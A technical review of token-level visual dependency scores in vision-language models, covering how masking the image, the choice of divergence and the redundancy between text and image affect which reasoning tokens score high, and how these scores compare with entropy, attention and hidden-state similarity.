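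Measuring the direct effect has practical advantages. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) hide one anatomical region at a time and rescore the model's original answer. They rescore that answer instead of generating a new one because this isolates the effect on the model's original prediction and avoids sampling noise.

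### Image information in hidden states

Masking the image changes the model's internal state even though the words stay the same. At every text position, each layer of a transformer computes a vector called a hidden state, which later positions can attend to. When the image is visible, a hidden state can contain facts about the image that the word at that position does not express. For example, the hidden state at the word "triangle" might contain the triangle's colour even if the trace never mentions colour.

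Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models use information stored in this way. They paired images that call for different answers to the same question, ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image, and replaced the hidden states of the question's words with those from a run on the other image. When the question asked where one object was relative to another, the model's answer followed the substituted hidden states in 98% of cases with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. When the question asked what an object was, the answer followed them in 0% and 3% of cases, so the model was taking the object's identity from the image tokens.

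The masked run for the visual dependency score hides the image from the beginning and recomputes every hidden state. This removes the image information that the model would have taken directly from the image tokens, as well as what earlier text positions would have passed on through their hidden states. Salazar and colleagues use "direct pathway" only for the first of these, so their term is narrower than the direct effect that the score measures.

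Other designs isolate different parts of this influence. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen et al., 2026) lets the image and text interact normally in the early layers and blocks the image tokens only in the later ones, so its comparison leaves out image information that the text positions have already absorbed. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi et al., 2026) cuts off access to the image from a chosen point in the response but keeps the hidden states computed up to then.

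| Procedure | Earlier words | Earlier hidden states | Influence it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual dependency score | Fixed | Recomputed without the image | Current access to the image and silently stored information |
| Cutting off access partway through | Fixed up to the cut | Kept | Access to the image after the cut |
| Writing a new response with the masked input | Rewritten | Recomputed | Both of these, plus what the earlier words convey |

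Osaka and colleagues also showed that the words a model has written don't alone determine how much it still needs the image. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour in one part of a synthetic scene, then replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning with and without letting the question's words attend to the image. Cutting off the image after those 64 tokens lowered accuracy by 6 points (from 87% to 81%) when the question's words could attend to it, and by 14 points (from 80% to 66%) when they could not. The experiment doesn't identify which hidden states made the difference, because the authors recomputed the states and let the model write the rest freely.

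### Image information in written words

Suppose a diagram labels an angle as 50° and the question does not give the number. The model writes "The angle is 50°, so half is 25°". To score "25", the masked run supplies everything before it, including "50". Halving 50 does not require a diagram, so the probability of "25" might fall only from 0.97 to 0.95. If we treat all other continuations as a single alternative, the score is

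$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.95}+0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.05}\approx 0.005\text{ nats}$$

Suppose, though, that the model would write "50" 97% of the time with the diagram but only 10% of the time without it. The score at "50" is then about 2.10 nats, more than 400 times the score at "25". If the model wrote a new response with the diagram hidden, it would usually halve some other number, so it would be much less likely to reach 25. The diagram's total effect on "25" is therefore large, but nearly all of it passes through the written "50", which is held fixed when "25" is scored.

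The influence has not vanished from the trace as a whole. Average the sum of the exact scores over responses that the model samples with the original image, and the result is the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid I',x)\big)$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It holds because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The right-hand side is a total effect because each distribution covers everything the model might write from the first token onwards. The scores divide that effect among the positions according to where it first appears in the text. The diagram's influence on the arithmetic is counted at "50" and not again at "25".

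Ranking tokens by score therefore works well for finding the steps where information from the image enters the text, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the reasoning depends on the image. A long derivation could score close to zero at every token except one number, even though the whole derivation depends on that number.

Written reasoning can also carry an influence without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) studied text-only models whose prompts contained a hint, such as an answer that a professor supposedly favoured. It separated the hint's direct effect on the final answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was appreciable even when the reasoning did not mention the hint. An image could presumably act in the same way, leading a model to choose one solution method over another even if the model never describes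 the feature that prompted the choice.

A token's visual dependency score cannot recover this indirect part. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes, a controlled direct effect does not capture indirect effects. Pearl shows that subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in linear systems, but a language model is not linear, so subtraction is not a general solution. Measuring the indirect effect requires a separate experiment on the words. Osaka and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that a model can rely on written facts instead of the image, since cutting off access to the image reduced accuracy before the model had stated the colours it needed but caused no observed loss afterwards.

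### What the usual interpretation assumes

People who use the score generally want to treat a high value as a sign that the model used the image, and a low value as a sign that it did not. This depends on four assumptions:

1. The masked input fairly represents having no information from the image. If it doesn't, the score includes the model's reaction to the mask or leaves out information that the mask failed to remove.
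2. The prefix is still plausible when the image is hidden. If it isn't, the score can reflect confusion over text that does not fit the input.
3. The text and the image do not supply the same fact. If they do, the score can be close to zero even though the model took the fact from the image.
4. Only the image's effect on the prediction is at issue. A high score does not establish that the model perceived the image correctly or that the token influenced the final answer.

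### A fair reference

Huang and colleagues define the altered image as "non-informative", but whether a particular mask meets that definition has to be tested, and a black rectangle is itself an image with content. Suppose a model has to say whether a photograph shows day or night. It gives "day" a probability of 0.7 without any image and 0.95 with a daytime photograph, but with a black image it gives "night" a probability of 0.9.

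That position scores 0.20 nats against the no-image prediction and 1.99 nats against the black image, ten times as much, because the black image pushes the model toward the opposite answer. The reverse problem occurs with a night-time photograph for which the model gives "night" a probability of 0.95. The score is 0.96 nats against the no-image prediction but only 0.02 nats against the black image, which would wrongly suggest that the model had ignored the photograph.

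Qin and colleagues share the concern that altered images may not resemble a model's normal inputs. Blocking attention to the image avoids showing the model an altered one, but a prompt that refers to an image the model cannot access may also be unusual. The size of these distortions depends on the model and the mask, and researchers can estimate it by comparing masks in experiments.

### A plausible prefix

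The prefix can be very unlikely when the image is hidden. By the chain rule, the per-token divergences add up, on average, to the divergence for the whole response. At Huang and colleagues' average of 0.09 nats per token, a 300-token response has a total of 27 nats. Such a response is therefore about $e^{27}$, or 500 billion, times as likely with the original image as with the masked one, using a geometric average.

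This ratio causes no problem when the prefix still reads as an ordinary solution, for example when it has 50° where the masked model would have guessed 60°. A prefix that conflicts with the masked input, such as "the diagram shows a circle" next to a black image, is more serious. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) explicitly assumes that we know how a system responds to combinations of causes that never occur together, and notes that observational data cannot supply this knowledge. The same assumption applies here. A neural network will produce an output for any combination, but its training may do little to make that output sensible.

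The resulting error can raise or lower the score. A model that has learned to correct itself might respond to the conflict by predicting "Wait" at the start of the next sentence. If the probability of "Wait" there rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and the other words keep their relative proportions, the position scores 0.31 nats, more than three times Huang and colleagues' average, even though no visual fact belongs there. Alternatively, the model might infer from the text what the image showed, which would lower the scores of later visual words. Early positions are less prone to either error because fewer statements that could conflict with the mask come before them.

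### The same fact in text and image

Suppose the question and the diagram both give the 50° angle. With the diagram present, the model gives "50" a probability of 0.99. With the diagram deleted, it can still copy the number from the question, so the probability falls only to 0.98 and the score is 0.003 nats. Even so, the model may have taken the number from the diagram in the original run and switched to the question only when the diagram was deleted.

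Salazar and colleagues observed a similar switch inside models. When they blocked the route a model normally used to recognise an object, the model could get the information through the question's hidden states and still do the task. They conclude that removing a component can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Osaka and colleagues found a similar effect with written descriptions. When they supplied a list of every object's colour, cutting off the image no longer reduced their main model's accuracy on counting tasks, but a list without the colours did not offer the same protection. A low score therefore shows that the model could make nearly the same prediction from the text alone, though it may still have used the image when it was available.

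Janzing and colleagues' work explains why mutual information has the same blind spot. If one cause is an almost perfect copy of another, then once you know one of them, the other adds almost no information, however strongly it influences the outcome. Their own measure replaces the cause with a random draw that ignores the other causes. For an image, this means averaging the model's predictions over images drawn without regard to the question or the prefix. The mean score against that average splits up in the same way as before:

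$$\text{causal strength}=\mathcal{I}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,m_{\text{random}})$$

Here both terms on the right are also averaged over prefixes, and $m_{\text{random}}$ is the average prediction over the randomly drawn images. The second term is now a legitimate part of the influence. A random diagram will often show a number other than 50, and if the model's prediction moves towards that number, the model is using the diagram. If a diagram labelled 60° lowers the probability of "50" to 0.5, using that diagram as the reference raises the score from 0.003 to 0.64 nats.

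The choice of reference therefore depends on the purpose. Deleting the image tests whether the model needs it, given the text. Substituting an image that contradicts the text tests whether the model responds to the image even when the text already contains the answer. Because a contradictory image supplies information of its own, it can expose redundancy between image and text, but it is a poor "no information" case.

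### Dependence, correctness and the final answer

As the black banana example showed, a token can score high even when the image made it less likely. *Anchoring What Matters* (2026) therefore uses a signed score based on the written token's probabilities under the original and corrupted images. The score is positive when the token is more likely with the original image and negative when it is more likely with the corrupted one. A negative score may indicate a hallucination or a token unrelated to the image. When Xiong and colleagues hide part of an X-ray, they count only drops in probability, because they interpret a rise as evidence that the hidden region contradicted the answer.

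Even a signed score does not distinguish correct perception from a mistake. Suppose a smudged label reads 50°, but the model reads it as 60° and gives "60" a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.1 without the image. If all other tokens are grouped as a single alternative, the position scores 1.76 nats, and the signed score is also positive. The image caused the model to write "60", but the model misread it. Detecting that error requires a separate check against the image.

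A token with a high score may also have no effect on the answer. If a model begins by noting that a triangle is blue, the word "blue" could depend heavily on the image, but the colour doesn't affect the triangle's angles. A token with a low score, such as "25" at 0.005 nats, could still determine the answer. To find out whether a word influences the answer, you have to change the word and let the model continue from there.

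## Which tokens score high, and whether independent labels agree

Most measurements of the score come from Qwen2.5-VL models solving geometry problems. A few tokens score high and most of the rest score close to zero. The high-scoring tokens include many numbers and geometric terms, as you would expect if the score picks out words that come from the diagram. But a plausible list of words is weak evidence, so several groups have also compared the scores with labels from other sources or with the results of a different intervention.

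### How concentrated the scores are

Huang and colleagues scored every token that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for the vision-dominant problems in MathVerse, which put most of their information in the diagram. They describe the number of tokens as falling exponentially as the score rises. Ye and colleagues found a similar long tail on the same problems with the 3-billion-parameter model, though they blocked attention to the whole image instead of blackening about half of it as Huang and colleagues did. The pattern therefore does not depend on one particular mask.

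The 3.2% of reasoning tokens that Cho and colleagues selected, which held 74.1% of the total score, show how heavy the tail can be. They came from responses to validation problems in Geometry3K, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams. A true exponential distribution is much less concentrated. In one of those, the top fraction $f$ of tokens holds a share of

$$f\,(1-\ln f)$$

which is only 14% for the top 3.2%. Noise in the one-token estimates probably accounts for some of the gap, but "exponential" still seems to understate how much of the score sits in a few tokens.

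The traces Huang's group measured had a mean score of 0.09 nats. If their scores were as concentrated as those in Cho's sample, the top 3.2% of tokens would average about 2.1 nats and the others about 0.02. If the model is certain of a word when it sees the image, that word scores 2.1 nats when its probability without the image is 12%, and 0.02 nats when that probability is 98%. The two groups used different masks and problems, so these averages are only rough estimates.

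Sparse scores are good evidence that image information enters the text at few places, but they can't reliably show how many of the later steps need it. As the example of halving a 50° angle showed, a solution can rely on the diagram at every step and still have a sparse set of scores. Much of any text is also easy to predict from the words just before it, such as the second half of a long word or the closing bracket of a formula. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of tokens is critical for visually grounded reasoning is therefore stronger than their measurement supports.

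The averages for whole traces also vary. They have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a long right tail, which pulls the mean of 0.09 above the most common value. Huang and colleagues infer from this that some correct solutions rely on perception much more than others. However, the plot pools different problems, and a diagram with six labels to read should produce a higher average than a diagram with one. To test their claim, you would have to compare correct traces for the same problem.

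Zhang and Liao come closer to such a comparison because they sampled 128 traces for each of 100 questions. Tokens from correct traces were more common at high scores, while tokens from incorrect traces were concentrated near zero. This may mean that correct solutions use the image more. But the incorrect traces were also longer, and extra algebra adds low-scoring tokens even if the model read the diagram equally well.

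### Numbers, shapes and connectives

According to Huang and colleagues, the high-scoring tokens are mostly numbers, geometric concepts and logical operators. Ye and colleagues tested part of this by using spaCy, a language-processing library, to label the part of speech of each word in the traces. Taken together, numerals, nouns, verbs and adjectives had a noticeably higher mean score than everything else. When the model's tokenizer split a word into pieces, each piece took the whole word's label.

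In one annotated solution, Huang and colleagues highlight the top 40% of tokens, which include "circumference", "arc", the name of triangle OAB and the number 25. They also cite 25 as an example of a direct observation. The solution appears to be for the circle problem described earlier. If so, 25 is not quite a direct observation, because the solver gets 25° by halving an angle given in the question and needs the diagram only to justify the halving. A high score at "25" would still make sense, since that step depends on the diagram.

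The same solution also has "Since" and "Therefore" highlighted. Huang and colleagues argue that visual dependency spreads from the facts in the diagram to the words that connect the steps of the proof. But in *Visual-OPSD*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found almost no divergence on function words and connectives, and high divergence on spatial words ("left"), objects ("statue", "bench") and quantities ("141.7").

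The 40% cut-off alone could explain most of this disagreement. In Cho's sample, the tokens ranked between 4% and 40% together account for at most 19.9% of the total score. The mean across all tokens is 0.09 nats, so the tokens in this range would average no more than about 0.05 nats. "Since" could therefore rank in the top 40% with a score close to zero.

A connective can also respond to the image for a good reason. Suppose the model is about to start a sentence, and the diagram shows that two sides are equal. It might give "Since" a probability of 0.6 with the diagram and 0.3 without it, because it has a premise to state only in the first case. If the other words keep their relative proportions, the score is

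$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx 0.19\text{ nats}$$

which is twice the average for a trace, though still small next to a number that the model can get only from the diagram. Noise could have the same result. There are many reasonable ways to start a sentence, and a one-token estimate depends on which of them the model happened to write.

The two groups also measured different things. Li, Gao and colleagues studied ThinkMorph, a model that can generate its own intermediate pictures while it reasons. They compared its predictions with and without those pictures, keeping the original problem image in both cases. If "Since" is likely because of the original image, it should score close to zero in this comparison. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what happens to connectives when the problem image is hidden.

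Li, Gao and colleagues also report much higher scores, with a mean of 4.64 nats per token over 1,000 examples, about 50 times the 0.09 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mean ranged from 3.51 on charts to 6.84 on jigsaw puzzles. They attribute the divergence solely to the pictures, but the input with pictures also contained two extra instructions. One told the model that the pictures showed steps on the way to the correct answer, and the other told it to reason independently. Some of the 4.64 nats may come from this text.

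So the cut-off is enough to explain the highlighted connectives, and the different contrast is a second reason not to expect agreement. Neither paper reports a mean score for words like "Since", which would show how much they depend on the problem image. That score would probably be modest, since conjunctions and adverbs are in the lower-scoring group in Ye's averages.

The ThinkMorph study also shows that large scores need not mean large effects on accuracy. The pictures the model generated while reasoning shifted its predictions on a fixed text by several nats per token, but when it had to reason without generating pictures, its average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell only from 70.63% to 69.90%. A model can often reach the same answer with different wording or by a different route, and token-level divergence does not distinguish those changes from ones that affect the answer.

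### Anchor words labelled by GPT-5

Ye and colleagues tested the score by having GPT-5 label which words need the image. They gave it the image, the question and the finished trace for MathVerse problems, and asked it to list the "visual anchors", defined as numbers, entities, spatial relations and geometric attributes that a reader could not deduce from the text alone. They then matched the listed words to tokens in the trace. The anchor tokens had a higher mean score than the other tokens ($p<0.001$, two-sample t-test).

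This is useful because the instructions to GPT-5 did not mention the scores. But the p-value is very little evidence of how well the labels and scores agree. It measures how surprising the difference would be if the group means were equal, and with 10,000 tokens in each group, a gap of only about 0.05 standard deviations is enough for $p<0.001$. The test also assumes that the tokens are independent, but tokens from the same trace share a prefix and an image, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

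Even a large gap between the mean scores of anchor and non-anchor words would not show that the score identifies individual anchors. Suppose one anchor in ten scores 3 nats, the other nine score 0.02, and every non-anchor scores 0.05. The anchors average 0.32 nats, more than six times the non-anchor average, but nine in ten anchors score below every non-anchor. To use the score as a detector, we would need to know what fraction of high-scoring tokens are anchors and what fraction of anchors score high.

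Another problem is that most anchors are numbers and nouns, which score higher than other words in general. The gap between anchors and other tokens could therefore partly reflect the difference between content words and grammatical words. A more informative test would compare numbers that appear only in the diagram with numbers that the question already gives. If the score works as intended, the numbers that appear only in the diagram should score much higher.

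The labels can also disagree with the score when neither is wrong. If the model reads "50" from the diagram and repeats it three times, GPT-5 may reasonably label "50" as an anchor, and text matching could mark every occurrence. Only the first should score high, because the later ones can be copied from the trace. GPT-5 also judges whether a reader would need the image, while the score measures whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prediction changes without it. The smaller model may guess a value that a careful reader would want to check in the image.

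Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMRPT*, gave a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, captions without their images and asked it to label the words that no one could infer from the language alone. Because the model never receives the image, it can't confuse words that describe something visible with words that require seeing the image, which is a real risk with GPT-5. They used the labels to choose which words to blank out in training and did not compare them with KL scores, but the same labels would make a good second check.

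### True and invented objects in captions

To check the scores against labels that didn't come from a language model, Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 images from COCO, where people have annotated the objects in each picture. A standard tool called CHAIR then extracted the objects mentioned in each caption and labeled them truthful if they were in the annotations and hallucinated if they weren't. The truthful objects had a higher mean score than the hallucinated ones.

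This comparison avoids the grammar problem because both groups are object names. The result is also consistent with the black banana experiment. If the model mentions a fork mainly because forks often come up in descriptions of dinner, hiding the picture should barely change the prediction.

Ye and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from language habits rather than the visual input. The score can't establish this, for two reasons. First, some hallucinations are misreadings of the picture, and these can score high, as the smudged angle label did. If a model mistakes a glass candle holder for a wine glass, the image led it to mention the wine glass.

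The second reason is that the score leaves out any influence the image has through earlier words. If the model sees a dining table and writes "a dining table set for dinner", the word "forks" stays likely when we hide the image, so it gets a low score. But without the image, the model would probably not have described a dinner. The low average for hallucinated objects therefore shows that the current view of the image matters less at those words, though the image may still have influenced them through the earlier text.

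A word's position could also affect its score. Late in a long caption, objects are easier to guess because the text has already described the scene. If hallucinations tend to come later than true objects, that alone would lower their scores. Comparing true and hallucinated objects at similar positions would control for this. The annotations may also be incomplete, and any visible object they omit is counted as a hallucination.

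The mean difference still supports using the score as one signal of whether a caption is accurate. But removing every low-scoring object could also remove real ones, because a real object that the text makes obvious, such as a plate at that dinner, can score as low as an invented one.

### Human labels for unusual tokens

Zhang and Liao had people label tokens that were outliers in their combination of score and entropy, rather than simply the highest-scoring tokens. They used correct traces as the reference, and about 7.6% of the tokens in incorrect traces were more than three standard deviations from it. Three annotators examined 200 of these outliers, each from a different trace. They classed 68.5% as perception errors, 18.8% as reasoning errors that misused valid visual evidence, and 3.7% as harmless noise.

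These numbers are striking, but the sample has no comparison group. All 200 tokens came from traces with wrong answers, where perception errors are common. If annotators had also labelled 200 ordinary tokens from the same traces, without knowing which were which, we could tell how much the statistical rule helps find perception errors. The rule would be very useful if 20% of the ordinary tokens were perception errors, but it would add little if 60% were.

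The excess of outliers may also be smaller than 7.6% suggests, because the expected rate of about 1% beyond three standard deviations assumes normally distributed pairs. Scores across a trace have a long tail, and if the scores of a single token such as "radii" do too, more than 1% will be outliers even in correct traces. The labels support the combination of score and entropy, but they do not show that a high score alone marks an error or a correct perception.

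### Changing visual facts in the text

The most informative of these checks, by Cho and colleagues, used one intervention to select tokens and another to test them. They selected the image-sensitive tokens in the usual way, by removing the image. For the test, they withheld the image throughout and supplied facts about the diagram as text.

The facts came from a checklist of short questions that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for each problem about what the diagram shows, such as the length marked on side AB. It left out questions that could be answered from the problem text. The vision-language model answered the checklist separately while looking at the image. Cho's group then ran the model twice over its original solution without the image, once with its checklist answers and once with altered versions. To alter the answers, the group swapped "yes" and "no", changed whole numbers by 1 and decimals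 by 0.1, and replaced letters with different ones. If the model's original answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one.

Suppose the solution contains "AB = 10" and the checklist also gives 10. The model can then predict "10" from the checklist without the image. If the checklist gives 11 instead, the probability of "10" should fall, while the probability of a word like "the" should hardly change. On average, the KL divergence between the two runs was more than 17 times as large at the image-sensitive tokens as at the others. Divergence was still higher at the image-sensitive tokens when Cho's team changed the selection cut-off from 3% to 2% or 4%.

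The image-sensitive tokens were also more probable with the original facts, by about 46% in geometric mean (0.38 nats per token). Their mean log-probability was higher with the original facts in 239 of 282 problems (84.8%).

This addresses a serious worry about the basic method, that a high score might only reflect the model's reaction to a missing image. Here the image is missing from both runs, so its absence cannot explain the difference. The tokens respond to a change in the value of a particular visual fact, which makes it more likely that many of them express the content of the diagram.

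The experiment lacks a control that makes an irrelevant change to the text. At some positions, almost any edit to the input changes the model's predictions. These positions would score high when the image is removed and shift again when the checklist is altered, even if they had nothing to do with the altered facts. To test for this, you could reword the checklist without changing its meaning, or alter a fact that the solution never uses. If the 17-fold difference shrank to two- or threefold under those edits, most of it would be specific to the relevant facts. If it stayed near 17, the tokens would be sensitive to edits in general.

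The image-sensitive tokens favour the original facts in 85% of problems. This makes pure instability less likely, because unstable predictions have no obvious reason to favour those facts. But Cho and colleagues don't report the figure for the remaining tokens, which might also favour the original facts, by a smaller amount, because they belong to a solution that fits those facts better.

The KL figures are also estimates, and the usual guarantee for the one-token formula does not apply because the model wrote these solutions with the image as input rather than a text checklist. A token that was likely with the image but very unlikely in both test runs could produce an unreliable estimate. The log-probability comparison doesn't have this problem, since it only uses the probabilities of the written tokens.

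Finally, the test relies on the model's own reading of the diagram, so a token can pass by repeating a misreading. When the model misread 10 as 12 and used 12 in its solution, the altered checklist contained the correct value, but the solution fitted the original, incorrect checklist better.

### Entropy, attention and hidden-state similarity

Researchers can look for visual tokens with any of three signals that take less compute, and they can calculate all three from a single run with the image.

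| Signal | What it measures | Tokens it tends to pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Visual dependency score | How far the prediction moves when the image is hidden | Numbers, geometric terms, spatial words |
| Entropy | How uncertain the prediction is with the image present | Checks, corrections and other turning points |
| Attention share | How much attention goes to the image tokens | Objects, text in the image, simple attributes |
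| Hidden-state similarity | How closely a text token's internal vectors resemble those of the image tokens | Shapes and spatial attributes |

Entropy differs most clearly from the KL score, because a number the model reads from a label in the image often has low entropy but a high score. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found that high-entropy tokens in Geometry3K traces often marked verification, correction or analysis. These tokens help locate decisions, but many have little to do with the image.

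The two measures are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose ten numbers are equally likely when the diagram is hidden. If the diagram makes one of them certain, the score is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats and the entropy is zero. If a blurred label narrows the choice to two equally likely numbers, the score is $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ nats and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The image strongly affects the prediction in both cases, but it determines the number only in the first.

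Zhang and Liao found this kind of difference in their 12,800 traces. Average entropy fell steadily as the score rose in correct traces but stayed high at every score in incorrect ones. They call the pattern in incorrect traces "non-resolving grounding" and suggest that the model looks at the image but fails to extract the necessary information. That is reasonable, but question difficulty may also contribute. Difficult questions produce more incorrect traces and more uncertainty, so a pooled average would show some of this pattern even if correct and incorrect traces for the same question looked alike.

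Attention is closer to the intended meaning but, as the earlier debate over it suggests, harder to trust. Zheng and colleagues calculate the fraction of attention that goes to image tokens, then average it over the words in a sentence and over several layers. They chose late layers partly because, in a test on 5,000 captions, the early layers barely distinguished between sentences and the contrast was strongest in the upper-middle layers. However, a strong contrast between sentences may not reflect how much each one needs the image, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

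Li, Gao and colleagues found that once ThinkMorph had generated a picture, the text that followed attended almost entirely to that picture and largely ignored the original image, whatever the new picture showed. Replacing the generated pictures with random noise made little difference to accuracy, so a high attention share at those words would not mean that the picture was useful. The KL score has a related weakness because it was also large for these pictures, but a large score does at least guarantee that they changed the predictions.

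Li, Kuang and colleagues proposed hidden-state similarity as a way to avoid both the second run and the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention usually don't keep. For each response token, they take the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the hidden state of every image token, and average over the $N$ image tokens and $L$ layers:

$$V_t=\frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\cos(h_{l,t},v_{l,n})$$

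Here $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state of response token $t$ at layer $l$, and $v_{l,n}$ is that of image token $n$. They sampled eight responses per question from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Correct responses had higher average similarity than incorrect ones, mainly because of the tokens with the highest similarity. The least similar tokens had about the same similarity in both groups.

Li and Kuang's group also ran the same responses without the image. The hidden states of high-similarity tokens changed much more than those of high-entropy tokens. This is interventional evidence that similarity tracks the image better than entropy does, but it concerns only hidden states, which can change a lot without changing the next word. The group did not compare similarity with KL directly by calculating both scores on the same tokens and reporting how often they agree.

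Similarity and the KL score are likely to disagree on some tokens. The similarity formula averages over the whole image, so a small label can have little effect on the result. If ten out of 1,000 image tokens cover the label and their similarity to a word rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average goes up by only 0.008. Similarity can also be misleadingly high. The hidden state for "triangle" may closely resemble the image tokens because the diagram contains a triangle, but if the question has already mentioned triangle OAB, the model can predict the word without the image. Similarity would mark the word as visual even though its KL score would be close to zero.

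## How the choice of mask and divergence changes the result

To compute a visual dependency score, you have to choose how to hide the image and how to compare the model's predictions with and without the mask. Either choice can change which tokens score high. Huang and colleagues blackened about half of each image, Ye and colleagues blocked attention to all of it, and both groups found a long-tailed distribution of scores. But two masks could produce distributions of the same shape while giving high scores to different tokens.

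### What each mask leaves in place

| Mask | What the model can still use | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random black patches | 40–50% of the image | Black squares that don't belong in the picture |
| Gaussian noise | Coarse light and dark areas | A texture unlike ordinary pictures |
| Blur | Layout, colours and large shapes | Small labels vanish but large ones survive |
| Grey canvas | The fact that there is an image | The image looks blank |
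| Deleted image tokens | The text | Later text moves to earlier positions |
| Blocked attention | The text, in its original positions | Text receives more attention than usual |
| Averaged values | Whatever the image tokens have in common | Different places in the image become identical |

Random black patches hide some facts in an image and leave others visible by chance. Suppose a diagram has one label, 50°, that fits inside a single patch of 14 by 14 pixels. In Huang and colleagues' setting, that patch stays visible in half of all draws. The masked run can then predict "50" as confidently as the original run, and the token scores close to zero. When the patch is black, the token could score 2.10 nats, as in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues draw one pattern per response, so whether "50" counts as vision-dependent depends on that single draw. Zhang and Liao black out 60% of the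 patches, which lowers the chance that the label stays visible from 50% to 40%. A larger label covers several patches and usually loses some of them, but the model may be able to read it from the rest.

Huang and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 189, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They chose this value so that a pixel has about a 50% chance of ending up at the minimum or maximum. The noise ruins individual pixels, but light and dark areas still differ in average brightness. A solid white area averages about 187 and a solid black one about 68, while the mean over a patch's 196 pixels fluctuates by only about 6. The noisy image can therefore still show the model where the large dark and light regions are.

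The blur has a radius of 6 pixels, so its effect depends on the size of the image. It makes a label 12 pixels high unreadable but barely affects one 100 pixels high. A word like "circle" could score close to zero with blur, because the blurred diagram still shows a circle, and much higher with the grey canvas, which replaces every pixel with the same mid-grey. Both scores would be valid, because the blur score mostly measures dependence on fine detail, while the canvas score measures dependence on anything in the picture.

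The remaining masks act inside the language model. Ye and colleagues blocked attention to the image tokens instead of deleting them, because deletion shifts the position of the text. The effect of that shift depends on the model. Qwen2.5-VL's position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. If the image comes before the question, deleting it doesn't change the distances within the question and response. It only brings them closer to any text before the image.

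Blocking attention to the image also increases attention to the text, because a token's attention weights always add up to one. If 20% of a token's attention normally goes to the image, blocking the image raises each of the token's weights on the text by a quarter. This could change a prediction even where the content of the image is irrelevant.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, avoid this by leaving the attention weights alone and changing the information they retrieve. In each layer, a text position receives a weighted sum of vectors called values, one for each token it attends to. Yu and colleagues replace the values of some image tokens with the average over all the image tokens in that layer. The image's contribution at position $t$ becomes

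$$\sum_{j\notin H_t}a_{tj}v_j+\sum_{j\in H_t}a_{tj}\bar v,\qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight on image token $j$, $v_j$ is its value and $N$ is the number of image tokens. The set $H_t$ contains the image tokens that receive unusually high attention, more than two standard deviations above the mean. The method therefore hides only part of the image, but putting every image token in $H_t$ would turn it into a whole-image mask. Some information would survive even then, since the average over a line drawing differs from the average over a photograph. Frank and colleagues' average over a whole dataset would remove that too.

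### Accuracy after training with different masks

Huang and colleagues tested four masks by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each one and measuring its average accuracy on eight benchmarks. They varied the comparison formula in a second set of runs.

| Mask | Comparison | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 55.0 |
| Black patches | KL divergence | 57.5 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 56.5 |
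| Blur | KL divergence | 56.4 |
| Grey canvas | KL divergence | 56.4 |
| Black patches | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 56.9 |
| Black patches | Drop in the written token's probability | 50.3 |

With KL divergence, all four masks beat the baseline by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so even a crude mask seems to provide a useful training signal. The ranking among the masks is less certain, because Huang and colleagues give one figure per recipe, with no range over repeated training runs. Changing a routine setting can matter as much as changing the mask. When they kept the black patches but sampled five responses per question instead of eight, accuracy also fell to 56.5%.

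The masks' relative performance also varied by benchmark. Blur and the grey canvas tied on average, but blur scored 2.1 points higher on Geometry3K and the canvas scored 1.9 points higher on MathVerse. On DynaMath, another mathematics benchmark, all four masks scored within half a point of each other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best mask may depend on the task.

They suggest that black patches work best because the model has to reason from incomplete visual evidence, which is harder than reasoning from a degraded version of the whole image. But in their method the masked run only scores finished responses, so the model never reasons with the masked image. If black patches really are better, it must be because they lead to a better choice of tokens, or better weights for whole responses. A half-visible diagram may still make sense alongside the response, so that the masked predictions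 are less distorted than with a blank one.

The ranking of masks can also reverse when the training method changes. Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *SIVA-RL*, compared random masking with PatchSwap, which replaces some patches of an image with copies of patches from elsewhere in it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each, using the altered images to shape its predictions. A simple version of PatchSwap that could copy from neighbouring patches averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for random masking. When they also weighted each training example according to how much the altered image reduced the model's reward, the simple PatchSwap reached 53.2% and random masking 51.1%. The masks were the same in both comparisons, so the accuracies don't measure mask quality alone.

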